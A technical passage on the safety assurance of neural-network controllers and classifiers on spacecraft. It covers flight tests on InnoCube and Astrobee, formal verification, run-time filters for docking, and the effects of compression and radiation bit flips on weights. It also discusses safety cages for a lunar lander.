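A controller can also be stable in the simulator and unstable in orbit. Suppose it removes 80 per cent of the pointing error each second. In a simulator without delays, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 2 degrees and then to 0.4. If each command takes effect two seconds late on the real satellite, the controller keeps correcting an error that has already gone. The error swings to −15.6 degrees, then to +21.5, and continues to grow. More training in the same simulator would not fix this, because the simulator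 does not include the delay.

Sudden changes in a controller's commands are harder to find by testing. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, warn that even small changes in a network's input have uncertain effects on its output. If each of three layers can magnify a difference tenfold, a change of 0.001 in the input can change the output by 1, enough to go from no torque to full torque. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) addresses this problem for a docking controller by bounding how much a difference in thrust can change the spacecraft's motion.

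Some jumps in the command come from the task itself. A satellite that points directly away from its target can turn either way, and a sensor error of a hundredth of a degree may decide which. If the error keeps changing sign, the command can reverse every second. InnoCube's PD controller has the same problem as the learned one, because both take the shorter way round. A simple rule that keeps the satellite turning in its initial direction would solve the problem for both.

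### InnoCube in orbit

InnoCube's first manoeuvre under the network's control took place on 30 October 2025. The satellite came within 1 degree of its target on all axes after 114 seconds and stayed there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recording. The team had trained this version before the operators tightened the limits on rotation and wheel speed, so the team then trained the network further with the new limits.

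In December, the new version of the network carried out two series of manoeuvres, one of seven and one of six, and came within 1 degree of the target every time. The PD controller did so in three of the seven and two of the six. This does not establish that the network is the better method, because nobody had tuned the PD controller for precision. The satellite's original mission needed a pointing accuracy of only 17 degrees. Thirteen successes are also a small sample. Even if all the manoeuvres were independent, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the network's failure rate is below about 21 per cent.

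The simulator did not model several problems with the wheels. They took up to 20 seconds to respond after the team switched them on, sometimes failed to respond to commands at low speed, and reported false jumps in speed. In the series of seven manoeuvres, the satellite took 66 seconds on average to settle, compared with 34 seconds in simulation. The network worked despite these differences, but a safety-case claim that the satellite would settle within 40 seconds would have been wrong for all seven.

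The accuracy figures also need caution, because the network steered by the same orientation estimate that the team used to score it. InnoCube made this estimate during the tests by adding up readings from its gyroscopes, which measure rotation. A constant gyroscope error would therefore not show up in the results, although Djebko and colleagues call them conservative because the readings contain sensor errors. If the error were 0.02 degrees a second, the satellite would drift 2.4 degrees in two minutes while the data showed it on target. The tests are good evidence that the network can control the wheels, but weaker evidence of where the satellite was pointing.

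As a fallback, the team built a safety cage of the kind the ECSS machine learning handbook recommends. It limited the torque and speed of the wheels, and a separate program monitored the telemetry. If the satellite had turned faster than 20 degrees a second, the program would have switched the controller off and left the satellite to drift. InnoCube can drift safely because solar panels on all its long sides give it enough power even while it tumbles. The cage was never triggered, so the flights did not test the fallback.

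Some time after the controller stops, the satellite also turns off its wheels to save power, and as a wheel slows down, its angular momentum passes to the satellite. By the published figures, stopping the wheel along the satellite's long axis from its top permitted speed of 700 revolutions a minute could add about 24 degrees a second to the satellite's rotation. That is more than the limit that triggers the cage. The wheel would rarely be at full speed when this happened, but the hazard analysis should include the calculation.

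### Astrobee on the space station

Five months before InnoCube's first test, the US Naval Research Laboratory tried a learned controller on Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres across that uses electric fans to fly around inside the International Space Station. Winget (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning is Making a Buzz in Space* that a team of three prepared the experiment in three months.

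*Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of the network, which had two hidden layers of 64 units and set the robot's force and torque. Training rewarded the network for getting close to the goal and penalised it for moving fast. It began with a single easy task, a move of half a metre, and went through 22 levels with more varied goals and masses. In simulation, the resulting network stopped the robot within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of the goal in 92 per cent of trials, while one trained without these levels succeeded in less than 10 per cent.

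*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes during the flight test on 27 May 2025. The robot left its dock, turned, moved half a metre and then failed to dock. When its position error passed a set limit, the software switched automatically to Astrobee's standard controller, which held the robot still. An operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded even though the radio link dropped out. At the 8 per cent failure rate seen in the simulations, the chance of at least one failure in eight manoeuvres is about even, so one failure is not surprising.

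This is the only one of these flights in which a fallback had to take over from the network, and the fallback worked. The cause of the failure is uncertain, but Chapin and colleagues suspect a fault in the robot's estimate of its own position. If so, the standard controller received the same faulty estimate but could tolerate the error because it only had to hold the robot still, which is much easier than docking. A fallback that had to back away from a nearby spacecraft might have failed with the same error.

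The learned controller was less accurate than the standard one and drifted more to the side. In simulations with changed masses, where learning should help most, the standard controller did about as well as the learned one. Neither Astrobee nor InnoCube met NASA's condition for using AI, because conventional controllers already did both jobs. Both were demonstrations, and the teams hope to move on to harder jobs. The Astrobee team, for example, wants to try carrying objects of unknown mass and recovering from a failed thruster.

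### Later flights and smaller jobs for the network

The US Air Force Research Laboratory announced in July 2026 that, in another test, a network trained by reinforcement learning had controlled a small satellite's orientation within a single orbit, without human help (AFRL, 2026). The satellite also carried a watchdog that looks for unfamiliar situations and a guardrail designed to intervene near safety limits, but both ran in shadow mode and could not act. Shadow mode is a sensible way to measure how often a guardrail would interrupt a controller that is working correctly, but it gave the satellite no protection. The announcement mentions no other fallback and gives no pointing errors.

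The checks stayed on during a test on a satellite owned by NOVI Space. Shield AI (2026) reports that its Hivemind software planned the satellite's imaging, battery use and pointing, and that the satellite carried out 189 of Hivemind's commands in 24 hours. Software from another company, Sedaro, approved each command first. Shield AI does not report how many commands were rejected, which would be more informative about the checks, or whether Hivemind used reinforcement learning for this job. Stanford (2025) describes a separate test of machine-learning-based control on Astrobee, meant to help the robot find its way around the station.

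Designers can reduce the risk by giving the network less to do. Whitney and Melville (2025) describe a design for a satellite about the size of InnoCube in which the network chooses an action, such as "point the panels at the Sun", and conventional control software carries it out. A bad choice can still waste power or point the satellite the wrong way, but it can't make the wheels switch back and forth every second. A short list of actions also lets engineers examine each one in a hazard analysis. In another design, the network only adds a small correction to a conventional controller's command. Airbus planned to use such corrections in an experiment on ESA's OPS-SAT satellite, but Djebko and colleagues report that full control by the network never got beyond simulation and ground tests.

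### Proving a bound on the output

Formal verification checks every input in a set at once, so it can find a sudden command that tests missed. As with the proofs in the ECSS handbook, the calculated bounds on the output must lie within the safe range, and the difficulty is making them tight enough.

Suppose a network's command is h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ both equal ReLU(x), and x lies between −1 and 1. ReLU, the rectified linear unit from the first section, replaces negative numbers with zero, so each unit lies between 0 and 1. Simple interval bounds treat the two units as independent, which gives the command a possible range from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1. The units are in fact always equal, so the command is always 0, but this method could not prove that it stays within a safety limit of 0.5.

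One remedy is to divide the input range into pieces. If x lies between 0.9 and 1, both units' values do too, so they differ by at most 0.1. Twenty pieces of this width cover the whole range. But dividing each of four inputs into 20 pieces gives 160,000 combinations, and doing the same for InnoCube's 39 inputs would give more than 10^50.

A more exact method keeps the formula for each unit. Both units equal x when x is positive and 0 when x is negative, so their difference is always 0. The verifier has to consider whether each unit is on or off, which for 40 units could mean 2^40 cases, or about a trillion. Good tools rule out most of them in groups. But *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) points out that the problem is NP-complete, so the worst cases probably take exponentially longer as networks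 grow.

### Proving a whole approach

Bounding each command does not ensure safe docking, because a push that is harmless 100 metres from the target can be dangerous at 1 metre. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) makes the same point about aircraft and argues that the verifier also needs a model of how each command moves the vehicle.

The obvious way to verify a learned controller is to follow every possible path step by step. In a test case from *POLAR-Express* (2023), a spacecraft starts somewhere in a box 2 metres wide, about 35 metres from the target, and the verifier has to show that the spacecraft obeys a speed limit for 120 steps. An exact verifier would need a separate copy of the network for each step. For a network with 40 units, 50 steps would require 2,000 units and up to 2^2000 cases.

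Mandal and colleagues avoid the copies by training a second network, called a certificate, which gives each state of the spacecraft a value V. The verifier then has to prove three things about single steps:

- At every permitted starting state, V is at most β.
- From any state outside the docking region where V is at most β, the next command lowers V by at least ε.
- In every unsafe state, V is at least α, which is larger than β.

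A spacecraft that starts where V is at or below β can only move to lower values of V, so it never reaches an unsafe state. V also has a lowest possible value, so it can't fall forever, and the spacecraft must eventually dock. If the verifier finds a state that breaks a rule, the software adds similar states to the training data and retrains both networks.

The researchers tried this on a 12-kilogram spacecraft that moves in two dimensions. Earlier simulations had shown that docking was easier to learn than obeying the speed limit. One network with two layers of 32 units docked in all 4,000 runs but kept to the limit in only 5 per cent of them. For the proof, the researchers used a smaller network, with two layers of 20 units. A single certificate worked only for starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis. A chain of five controllers, each bringing the spacecraft into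 the region where the next takes over, extended this to 11 metres. The whole chain took a little under six hours to compute.

The guarantee of eventual docking is weak because the proof requires V to fall by only 10^-7 per step, so a drop of 1 could take ten million steps. In simulation, similar networks docked in 50 to 60 steps on average. A mission with limited fuel would need a proof that docking happens within a set number of steps.

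The proved controller is also much smaller than those that have flown, with four inputs and 40 hidden units, compared with 128 hidden units in Astrobee's controller and 192 in InnoCube's. InnoCube's units follow a smooth curve instead of the ReLU's two straight pieces, so the exact on-or-off method does not apply to them directly. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes docking proofs of this kind as state of the art, but limited to systems with few inputs and commands and fairly simple motion. Djebko and colleagues list formal verification as future work.

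Even a complete proof covers only the model given to the verifier. In the docking study, the spacecraft is a point that cannot rotate, and the network always receives its exact position and speed. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) also replaces the round docking region with a square inside it and the curved speed limit with straight lines, because the tools require simple shapes. These replacements are harmless if each is stricter than the original rule. The proof does not cover a sticking thruster, a wrong position estimate or a flight computer that alters the network's numbers.

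### Filtering docking commands

Run-time assurance checks each command during flight and changes it if it would break a safety limit. It works with a network of any size, because it only needs the command and a model of the spacecraft's motion. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, use a speed limit that falls as the chaser approaches the target:

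v ≤ ν₀ + ν₁r

Here v is the chaser's speed and r is its distance from the target. The permitted speed at contact, ν₀, is 0.2 metres per second. The constant ν₁ is 4n, where n, the rate at which the target orbits the Earth, is 0.001027 radians per second. The chaser has a mass of 12 kilograms, and its thrusters can exert up to 1 newton along each axis.

At 100 metres, the speed limit is 0.2 + 0.004108 × 100 = 0.611 metres per second. Suppose the chaser is closing at 0.600 metres per second and the network commands the full push of 1 newton towards the target. Ignoring the small orbital forces, this adds 0.083 metres per second in one second. The chaser would then be moving at 0.683 metres per second, above the limit of 0.608 at its new distance. A simple filter replaces the command with a push of 0.10 newtons, which brings the chaser exactly to the limit.

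A more cautious filter acts earlier. It might let the margin h between the limit and the speed, here 0.0108 metres per second, shrink by no more than 10 per cent a second, which is about 0.0011 metres per second each second. The limit is already falling faster than that, by 0.0025 metres per second each second, as the chaser gets closer, so the filter replaces the push with gentle braking of about 0.017 newtons.

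Dunlap and colleagues compared four filters. Explicit filters check a formula like the one above. Implicit filters simulate what would happen if a backup controller took over, which helps when the safe states can't be written as a formula. The backup controller steers the chaser into an orbit around the target that takes no fuel to follow. Either type can replace an unsafe command with another or search for the smallest change that makes it safe.

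| Filter | Behaviour in simulation | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, switching | Lets the chaser run up to the limit, then holds it there | 1.00 |
| Explicit, smallest change | Slows the chaser before it reaches the limit | 3.25 |
| Implicit, switching | Jumps repeatedly between the original and backup commands | 11.31 |
| Implicit, smallest change | Looks the same as the explicit version | 13.33 |

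All four filters kept the chaser within its limits. The researchers recommend the smallest-change filters for real spacecraft if the computer can handle them, and the switching filters where computing power is limited. The repeated jumps in the third row would be a poor result for a filter meant to protect against erratic commands. The implicit filters predicted only five seconds ahead, while stopping from 10 metres per second takes two minutes at full thrust. The original commands came from an aggressive conventional controller, so the comparison does not show how a network would behave if a filter constantly altered its commands.

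The mathematics of a filter needs checking as carefully as the network. To guarantee the speed limit, the thrusters must be strong enough to slow the chaser as the limit falls, but the published condition for this compares a force with an acceleration. When the 12-kilogram mass is included, a chaser travelling at the limit from 10 kilometres away would need about 3.4 newtons of thrust, and it has only 1. A second rule caps the speed along each axis at 10 metres per second, so a straight approach along one axis needs at most about 0.8 newtons, which the thrusters can supply. But a team that trusted the printed condition and raised the cap could lose the guarantee without noticing.

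The constants also vary between studies. Mandal and colleagues set ν₁ to 2n, which allows 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) uses 7.5n for flying around a target to inspect it, which allows 0.97 metres per second at the same distance. A docking project would have to derive its own value from the strength of its thrusters and the impact both spacecraft can withstand.

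The filter also depends on accurate navigation data. If the measured speed at contact is 0.2 metres per second but the true speed is 0.3, the filter allows the approach and the chaser hits with more than twice the permitted energy. Errors in distance matter less for this rule, since an error of 20 centimetres changes the speed limit by less than a millimetre per second. But the chaser in the previous section, whose distance estimate was off by 20 centimetres, would still hit the target. The filter would never have intervened, because the chaser was closing at 5 centimetres per second, a quarter of the speed the rule allows at contact.

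## Compressed networks and radiation: when the flown model differs from the tested one

Tests and proofs apply to one set of weights. Engineers usually alter the weights before launch to fit the network on a small flight processor, and radiation can alter them again in orbit. The network that flies may therefore differ from the one that performed well on the training computer.

### The cloud detector on Φ-sat-1

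ESA launched Φ-sat-1 in September 2020 to test whether a satellite could sort its own pictures. Clouds spoil many pictures from space, and sending those to the ground wastes transmission time. *CloudScout* (2020) describes the neural network that does the sorting. The network labels a picture cloudy if clouds cover at least 70 per cent of it, so that the satellite sends down only the others. It runs on the Myriad 2, a commercial image-processing chip from Intel, taking about a third of a second per picture and drawing 1.8 watts.

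The serious mistake is to discard a clear picture. The mission required a rate of no more than 1.2 per cent for this error and an overall accuracy of at least 85 per cent. On the flight chip, the network met both requirements, with an error rate of 1 per cent and an accuracy of 92 per cent. But the team calculated these figures on all 43,092 pictures in its dataset, including those used for training. On 24 difficult pictures, with features such as snow and salt lakes, the network was right only 16 times.

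*PhiSat-1 successfully applies AI to process Earth Observation imagery in-flight* (Furano, 2020) reported after launch that the network had sorted the first data correctly. This showed that the equipment worked, but by the 3/n rule, a team would need about 250 clear pictures without a mistake to support a loss rate below 1.2 per cent. The network also changed. *The Φ-Sat-1 mission* (Giuffrida, Fanucci and Meoni, 2021) describes a version that marks the clouds within each picture, so the original classifier's 92 per cent does not apply to it.

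### From the training computer to the satellite

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. The Myriad 2 calculates with 16-bit numbers, while training usually produces 32-bit ones. The CloudScout team warned that converting the weights to 16 bits could change the network's behaviour unpredictably, so it simulated the rounding during training.

Many flight networks go further and store each weight as an 8-bit integer that counts steps of a fixed size. With a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.304 is stored as 30 steps, or 0.30. Suppose a unit multiplies 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, by their weights and adds up the results. The rounding errors of up to 0.005 mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 0.09. An error of that size can change the answer only if the original total was within 0.09 of the decision threshold.

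Pruning removes weights or whole channels that contribute little to the network's average performance, so it can remove a channel that matters only for a rare case, such as the telescope's half-hidden Sun.

Compilation translates the network into instructions for the chip and may change the order of additions. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, the numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are two apart, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Starting at 2,048 and adding 1 a thousand times therefore still gives 2,048, while adding the thousand ones together first gives 3,048.

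Finally, the team uploads the file, which may be damaged, out of date or meant for different camera settings.

An accuracy score can hide all of these changes. Suppose the original and converted networks each classify 920 of 1,000 pictures correctly, but the converted one corrects 30 old mistakes and makes 30 new ones. The new mistakes could all be on pictures of a half-hidden Sun. Listing the pictures on which the two versions disagree is therefore more useful than comparing their scores. ECSS mentions search tools that generate inputs to provoke such disagreements.

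The handbook suggests evaluating a compressed model on the test set again and repeating the other tests, including those with noisy and unfamiliar inputs. Engineers then rerun the tests on the flight hardware, where they also measure running time, memory and power. The handbook's recommendations are only advice unless the contract requires them. Formal proofs also need repeating, because rounding changes the function they cover.

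### Φsat-2: an accurate copy with wrong answers

Φsat-2, launched in August 2024, also carries a Myriad 2. *The ESA Φsat-2 mission* (Albani, Melega and Longepe, 2026) lists six AI applications that operators can update in orbit. *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2* (Szywala, Goudemant and colleagues, 2026) describes one that looks for algal blooms, sediment and oil at sea. The application cuts each image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. A network with about a million weights reduces each patch of sea to 16 numbers, and a statistical model scores how unusual those numbers are.

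The team rewrote the software from Python to Java and ran it on a ground copy of the satellite's systems. The conversion worked well, at least on one real picture. The anomaly scores, which range from 0 to 1, differed from the reference by 0.0006 on average, and the final labels differed on 6,560 of 16.8 million pixels, or 0.04 per cent. A score that crosses the threshold can change a whole patch of 1,024 pixels, so as few as seven patches could account for the difference in labels.

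The software still gave wrong answers on real pictures, marking large areas of normal sea as anomalies, mostly sediment. The team had trained it on simulated pictures that recorded the share of sunlight reflected, but the real pictures recorded the brightness of the light. The team had only divided the brightness values by 4,095 to bring them into a similar range. The simulated pictures also came from a satellite with a less sharp camera. Comparing ground and flight outputs cannot reveal such problems, because both versions make the same mistake.

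The team then retrained the software on 16 real pictures and tested it on eight others. It found 89 per cent of the anomalous patches with no false alarms, but only two of the eight pictures contained anomalies, and the scoring left out ambiguous pixels. In October 2026, Szywala and colleagues had yet to upload this version, so its performance on the ground is weak evidence of how it would perform in orbit.

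### How a particle changes a weight

A memory cell stores a bit as an electrical state. A charged particle that passes through the chip knocks electrons loose along its path. If the cell collects enough of this charge, the bit flips, which engineers call a single event upset. The cell still works, and writing the correct value again repairs the error.

Upsets differ from the gradual damage that radiation does to a chip. *Accelerating AI and Computer Vision for Satellite Pose Estimation* (2024) cites tests in which the Myriad 2 still worked after a total dose of 49 kilorads, but surviving that dose does not rule out flipped bits.

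The effect depends on how the software stores the number. A 32-bit number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent E and 23 for the fraction f:

value = ±(1 + f) × 2^(E − 127)

For a weight of 0.5, the fraction f is 0 and the stored exponent E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If a particle flips the first of these eight bits, E becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. In a 16-bit format like the Myriad 2's, flipping the first exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768.

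An 8-bit integer weight lies between −128 and 127 steps, and a single bit flip changes it by at most 128 steps. With a step of 0.01, flipping the top bit would change a weight of 0.5 to −0.78. This error is large, but much less likely to overwhelm the rest of the network than the error a flip can cause in a floating-point weight.

This limit applies only to the weights. An 8-bit network also needs scale factors, often floating-point numbers, to convert steps back into ordinary values. The chip usually adds up the products in 32-bit registers, where a flip can change the sum by billions of steps. The bit-flip test in the ECSS handbook covers only the model's parameters, so it would miss faults in those registers.

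### Fault injection and beam tests

In a fault injection experiment, researchers deliberately flip bits and count the wrong answers. Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Trade-Off Between Structured Pruning and Fault Tolerance*, simulated such faults in two 8-bit networks, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, which sort satellite images by land use. They flipped one random bit per run, in the inputs, weights, sums or outputs, and did 102,600 runs on every version of each network. Fewer than 0.3 per cent of the flips turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

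If particles flipped one bit an hour in such a chip, they would cause fewer than one wrong label in about two weeks of constant use. The undamaged networks already mislabel 2 to 3 per cent of images, so the extra errors hardly matter for sorting images, but they matter more for a docking camera. Vinck and colleagues warn that a flip can produce a confident wrong answer even on an easy image, which would get past a check that discards only uncertain answers.

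Pruning made each bit flip more harmful, but the smallest networks needed less than a fifth of the original calculations, which left less time for a particle to strike. At a fixed ten images per second, the estimated hourly failure rate stayed about the same for ResNet-18 and fell slightly for MobileNetV2. If a team used the time saved to process five times as many images, ResNet-18's hourly failure rate would rise about fivefold. The simulation assumed that the main memory was protected, so its results don't justify omitting that protection.

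A bit flip in a stored weight affects every picture until someone replaces the weight, whereas a fault in a calculation usually spoils only one answer. A rule that waits for three alarms in a row would not help, because the same damaged weight can cause all three. In *SPINE*, Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026) therefore let flips accumulate in the weights of a program on its intended processor and measure the effect layer by layer to find which layers need protection.

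Beam tests can supply the realistic flip rate that simulations need. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) reports a test of a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in short pulses, on a reprogrammable chip. A dose of 1.18 × 10^11 neutrons per square centimetre flipped 492 bits in the network's memory, about one every 46 seconds. The network used only 3.9 per cent of those bits, so a flip that could affect it occurred about every 20 minutes.

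Dividing 492 by the dose gives a cross-section of 4.17 × 10^-9 square centimetres. Engineers multiply this by the particle rate in orbit to estimate how often bits will flip. At an illustrative ten particles per square centimetre per second, the whole memory would have one flip about every nine months. This estimate is valid only if the particles in orbit flip bits as readily as the neutrons in the beam. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults* (2025) adds that beam tests alone may not reveal where a chip needs protection, so a project needs both methods.

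### Protections and their costs

| Protection | Benefit | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Repairs one flipped bit per word and detects two | Typically 8 extra bits for every 64 | Larger bursts, and faults in calculations |
| Checksums | Detect changed weights or calculations | Some memory and time | Cannot restore the weights, and can be corrupted themselves |
| Reloading weights | Removes accumulated flips | A protected copy and a short interruption | Errors continue until the next reload |
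| Range limits | Cut off extreme values inside the network | Very little time | Plausible wrong values pass |
| Running the network twice | Detects a fault that affects one run | Double the time and energy | Both runs may use the same damaged weights |
| Three hardware copies with a vote | Outvotes one faulty copy | More than three times the chip area and power | Faults in anything the copies share |

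Error-correcting memory has a serious weakness to bursts, in which one strike flips several neighbouring bits. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, simulated strikes on 8-bit weights and assumed that a third of them caused bursts. They measured how long a satellite could go without reloading the network before its error grew by half. Conventional error correction extended this time by only 7 per cent. Their method, which trains the network so that software can rebuild damaged weights from intact ones, almost doubled it. These results come from six simulated tasks, not from radiation-beam or flight tests.

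Ma and Bloom also warn that range limits suit classifiers better than networks that estimate a quantity. A docking network needs large internal values to represent a large distance, and limiting those values could make it underestimate the distance.

The right combination of protections depends on the hazard and the computing time available. A cloud detector may need only a checksum and a daily reload. A docking system might need two separately stored copies of the weights and a safety cage that does not depend on either copy. The wildfire satellite's computer already used 4.84 of its five seconds per picture, so it had no time to run the network twice.

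### Who is responsible for a flipped bit

Radiation can damage a model by flipping bits in the hardware that stores its weights, so the remedy is often a choice of memory or a schedule for reloading the weights. Suppose particles flip one stored bit every ten days, 1 per cent of flips make the network dangerous, and the satellite reloads the weights daily. A dangerous flip then occurs about once in 1,000 days and lasts half a day on average, so the network is dangerous 0.05 per cent of the time. With weekly reloads, the figure is 0.35 per cent.

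Calculating the risk requires the rate of bit flips from the hardware engineer, the share that are dangerous from the machine learning team, and the reloading schedule from the operations team. The system safety engineer should be responsible for the result, because a change by any of the three can invalidate it. Vinck and colleagues suggest using networks' natural tolerance of faults to justify less radiation protection in the chip. Less protection may be reasonable for a network that sorts pictures and has protected memory, but a project could accept it for a thruster controller only after tracing the remaining faults to their effects on the spacecraft.

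The critical design review is a good time to bring this evidence together, while the team can still change the design. The board should require:

- a record that identifies the exact flight file, the original weights and the conversion tools
- a list of changed answers on a fixed set of pictures, including the most dangerous cases, and the largest difference in any numerical output
- test results for the converted network on representative flight hardware, with real sensor data where they exist
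- fault injection in the weights, scale factors and calculations, including bursts, with each dangerous result traced to a hazard
- the expected rate of flips, the reloading schedule and the longest time a fault can remain undetected
- a tested procedure for updating the network and returning to the old version

Random fault injection, like other tests, can miss rare failures. A network with a million 8-bit weights has eight million bits. If 100,000 random flips produce no dangerous answer, the 3/n rule means that up to about 240 of the eight million bits could still be dangerous. The team should therefore also search the most sensitive layers systematically.

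### When the weights change in orbit

The Australian satellite SpIRIT shows how difficult reassessment can be. *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite* (Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in orbit, the satellite's cloud detector found only 18.5 per cent of cloudy pictures. The satellite could receive about 100 kilobytes a day, so uploading a full set of 2.5 million new weights, at four bytes each, would have taken about 100 days. The team instead sent labels for ten pictures already on board, and the satellite used them to retrain the network's last layer.

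The team tested the old and new versions on the same 20 pictures, so the new one did not benefit from an easier set. Correct answers rose from 2 to 19. But 17 of the pictures were cloudy, so a detector that always answered "cloudy" would have scored 17. Sixteen of the labels came from weather data instead of a person looking at the picture.

All ten training pictures were clear, which should normally make a network label more pictures "clear", but the number it labelled cloudy rose from 3 to 18. A review board should ask for an explanation before accepting the update. The satellite failed before the team could test the new version on the other 98 pictures it had planned to use.

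For a safety-related function, engineers should normally retrain on the ground, convert the new network with the recorded tools and repeat the full set of tests on a copy of the flight computer. They also need to repeat the fault injection, because changing the weights can change which bits are dangerous, and recalculate any confidence thresholds derived from the old network. After the upload, the satellite should verify the file's checksum and run the new network on a few stored reference pictures with known correct outputs. The new version can then run in shadow mode while the old one stays in control. After the switch, the old version remains in protected memory.

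## Lunar landing: hazards in the system and the safety cage

A satellite with a faulty new neural network can return to the old one and wait for instructions. A lander descending to the Moon keeps falling and has only a few minutes of fuel, so if its software rejects one altitude estimate, it has to act on another within seconds.

The ECSS machine learning handbook uses a lunar landing to explain how to design a safety cage. In its example, a learned component estimates the lander's distance to the surface, probably from a laser sensor (lidar), and other software uses the estimate to decide when to fire the engines.

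### Braking too late and too early

Suppose the lander is falling at 40 metres per second and its engines can slow it by 2 metres per second each second. It needs v²/2a = 40²/4 = 400 metres to stop. If the altitude estimate is 50 metres too high, the engines start at a true altitude of 350 metres, and the lander hits the ground at √(2 × 2 × 50) = 14 metres per second. If the estimate is 50 metres too low, the lander stops 50 metres above the ground. Descending the rest of the way at 2 metres per second takes 25 seconds, and countering the Moon's gravity for that long uses as much fuel as a change in speed of about 40 metres per second.

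ECSS therefore concentrates on late braking, which would probably end the mission. It considers early braking less serious if the lander has enough fuel and time to recover. However, the two landers discussed later in this section both crashed because their software underestimated their altitude.

### The parts of the cage

The first option is extra hardware, such as more lidars or a camera. Identifying a faulty sensor by majority vote takes at least three, because a disagreement between two shows only that one of them is wrong. If the mission can't carry more sensors, the safety cage has to be software. A conventional estimator runs continuously alongside the learned one. It is less precise, but its behaviour is easier to predict. The distribution check from the docking section flags unfamiliar input data, and a gate then selects the estimate used to control the engines.

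ECSS leaves the exact rule to the designers. A reasonable version might look like this:

| The two estimates | Input data | Altitude to use |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Familiar | Learned, because it is more precise |
| Agree | Unfamiliar | Conventional, because the agreement may be luck |
| Disagree | Unfamiliar | Conventional |
| Disagree | Familiar | Unclear without a third source |

The last row is the difficult one because the fault may be in the conventional estimator. ECSS suggests a referee that gives the conventional estimate more weight as the lander gets closer to the ground. This determines which estimate to use but provides no evidence that the estimate is right.

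*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes two older aircraft designs that the cage combines. In one, a monitor disconnects a bad output, which suits functions the aircraft can manage without. In the other, a backup takes over, which works only if something detects that the main function has failed. A lander needs both, because it can't land without an altitude. Fenn and colleagues warn that simple range checks may not be enough for a learned function, and that a more capable monitor is harder to verify.

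### From a railway "safety bag" to the handbook

The idea of the cage is older than neural networks in spacecraft. In 1985, Alcatel Austria began developing ELEKTRA, an electronic interlocking system that prevents railway signals and points from being set in ways that could make trains collide. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) reports that ELEKTRA had two channels with different designs, so that one mistake was unlikely to affect both. One channel issued commands, and the other checked them against explicit rules. ECSS cites a 1991 paper by P. Klein that calls this second channel a "safety bag". It was an expert system, a leading form of AI at the time, and it checked the commands of conventional software.

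A 2003 study called SPAAS reversed the roles, on the assumption that AI-based spacecraft software might be less dependable than classical algorithms. *Software Safety Supervision On-board Autonomous Spacecraft* describes the two resulting programs. A safety bag on the spacecraft monitors a set of safety properties and can refuse commands from the autonomous software. A "plausibility checker" on the ground examines procedures before operators upload them. ESA later used results from SPAAS to write requirements for autonomous software. Moving from railways to spacecraft is a large step because a falling lander has no safe state comparable to stopping the trains, which an interlocking can usually do when its channels disagree.

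ECSS took its vocabulary from *SMOF*, a framework that derives a monitor's rules from a hazard analysis. Machin, Dufossé and colleagues (2014), in *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking*, define the main terms with the example of a mobile robot:

- A safety invariant is a condition that must hold to avoid harm, such as a top speed of 3 metres per second. Breaking it causes immediate and irreversible damage.
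- A trigger condition becomes true earlier, for example at 2 metres per second, and starts an intervention.
- An inhibition is an intervention that prevents a change, such as locking the wheels of a stationary robot.
- An action (the "corrective action" of other texts) forces a change, such as applying the emergency brake.

The lander's invariant is that its altitude must never fall below its stopping distance. Firing the engines is an action, and refusing a command to shut them down high above the ground is an inhibition.

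A monitor must also let the system do its job, which Machin and colleagues call permissiveness. A robot with its brakes always on is safe but useless. In their example, a robot must not extend its arm at high speed. They divided the robot's possible speeds and arm positions into six combinations, one of which is catastrophic. One satisfactory set of rules brakes the robot if the arm is out and the speed is close to the limit, and stops a folded arm from extending at that speed or above.

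Machin and colleagues assume that the monitor's sensors are perfect and that its interventions work. A lander needs a margin for both assumptions. Suppose the cage takes two seconds to detect a problem and start the engines. In that time, a lander in free fall drops 83 metres and speeds up from 40 to 43.2 metres per second, so it then needs 467 metres to stop instead of 400. The delay therefore adds 151 metres to the distance needed. If the altitude measurement has a standard deviation (a typical error) of 30 metres, allowing for three standard deviations adds another 90 metres. The cage therefore has to trigger at about 641 metres.

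ECSS uses "safety invariant" more loosely, for a limit the system can cross and still avoid the catastrophe. A team should decide which meaning it is using, because here the two limits are more than 200 metres apart.

### How much disagreement to allow

The cage also needs a limit on how far the two estimates may differ. Suppose the learned estimate has a standard deviation of 20 metres and the conventional one 30 metres. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of √(20² + 30²) = 36 metres. A common limit is three standard deviations, or 108 metres.

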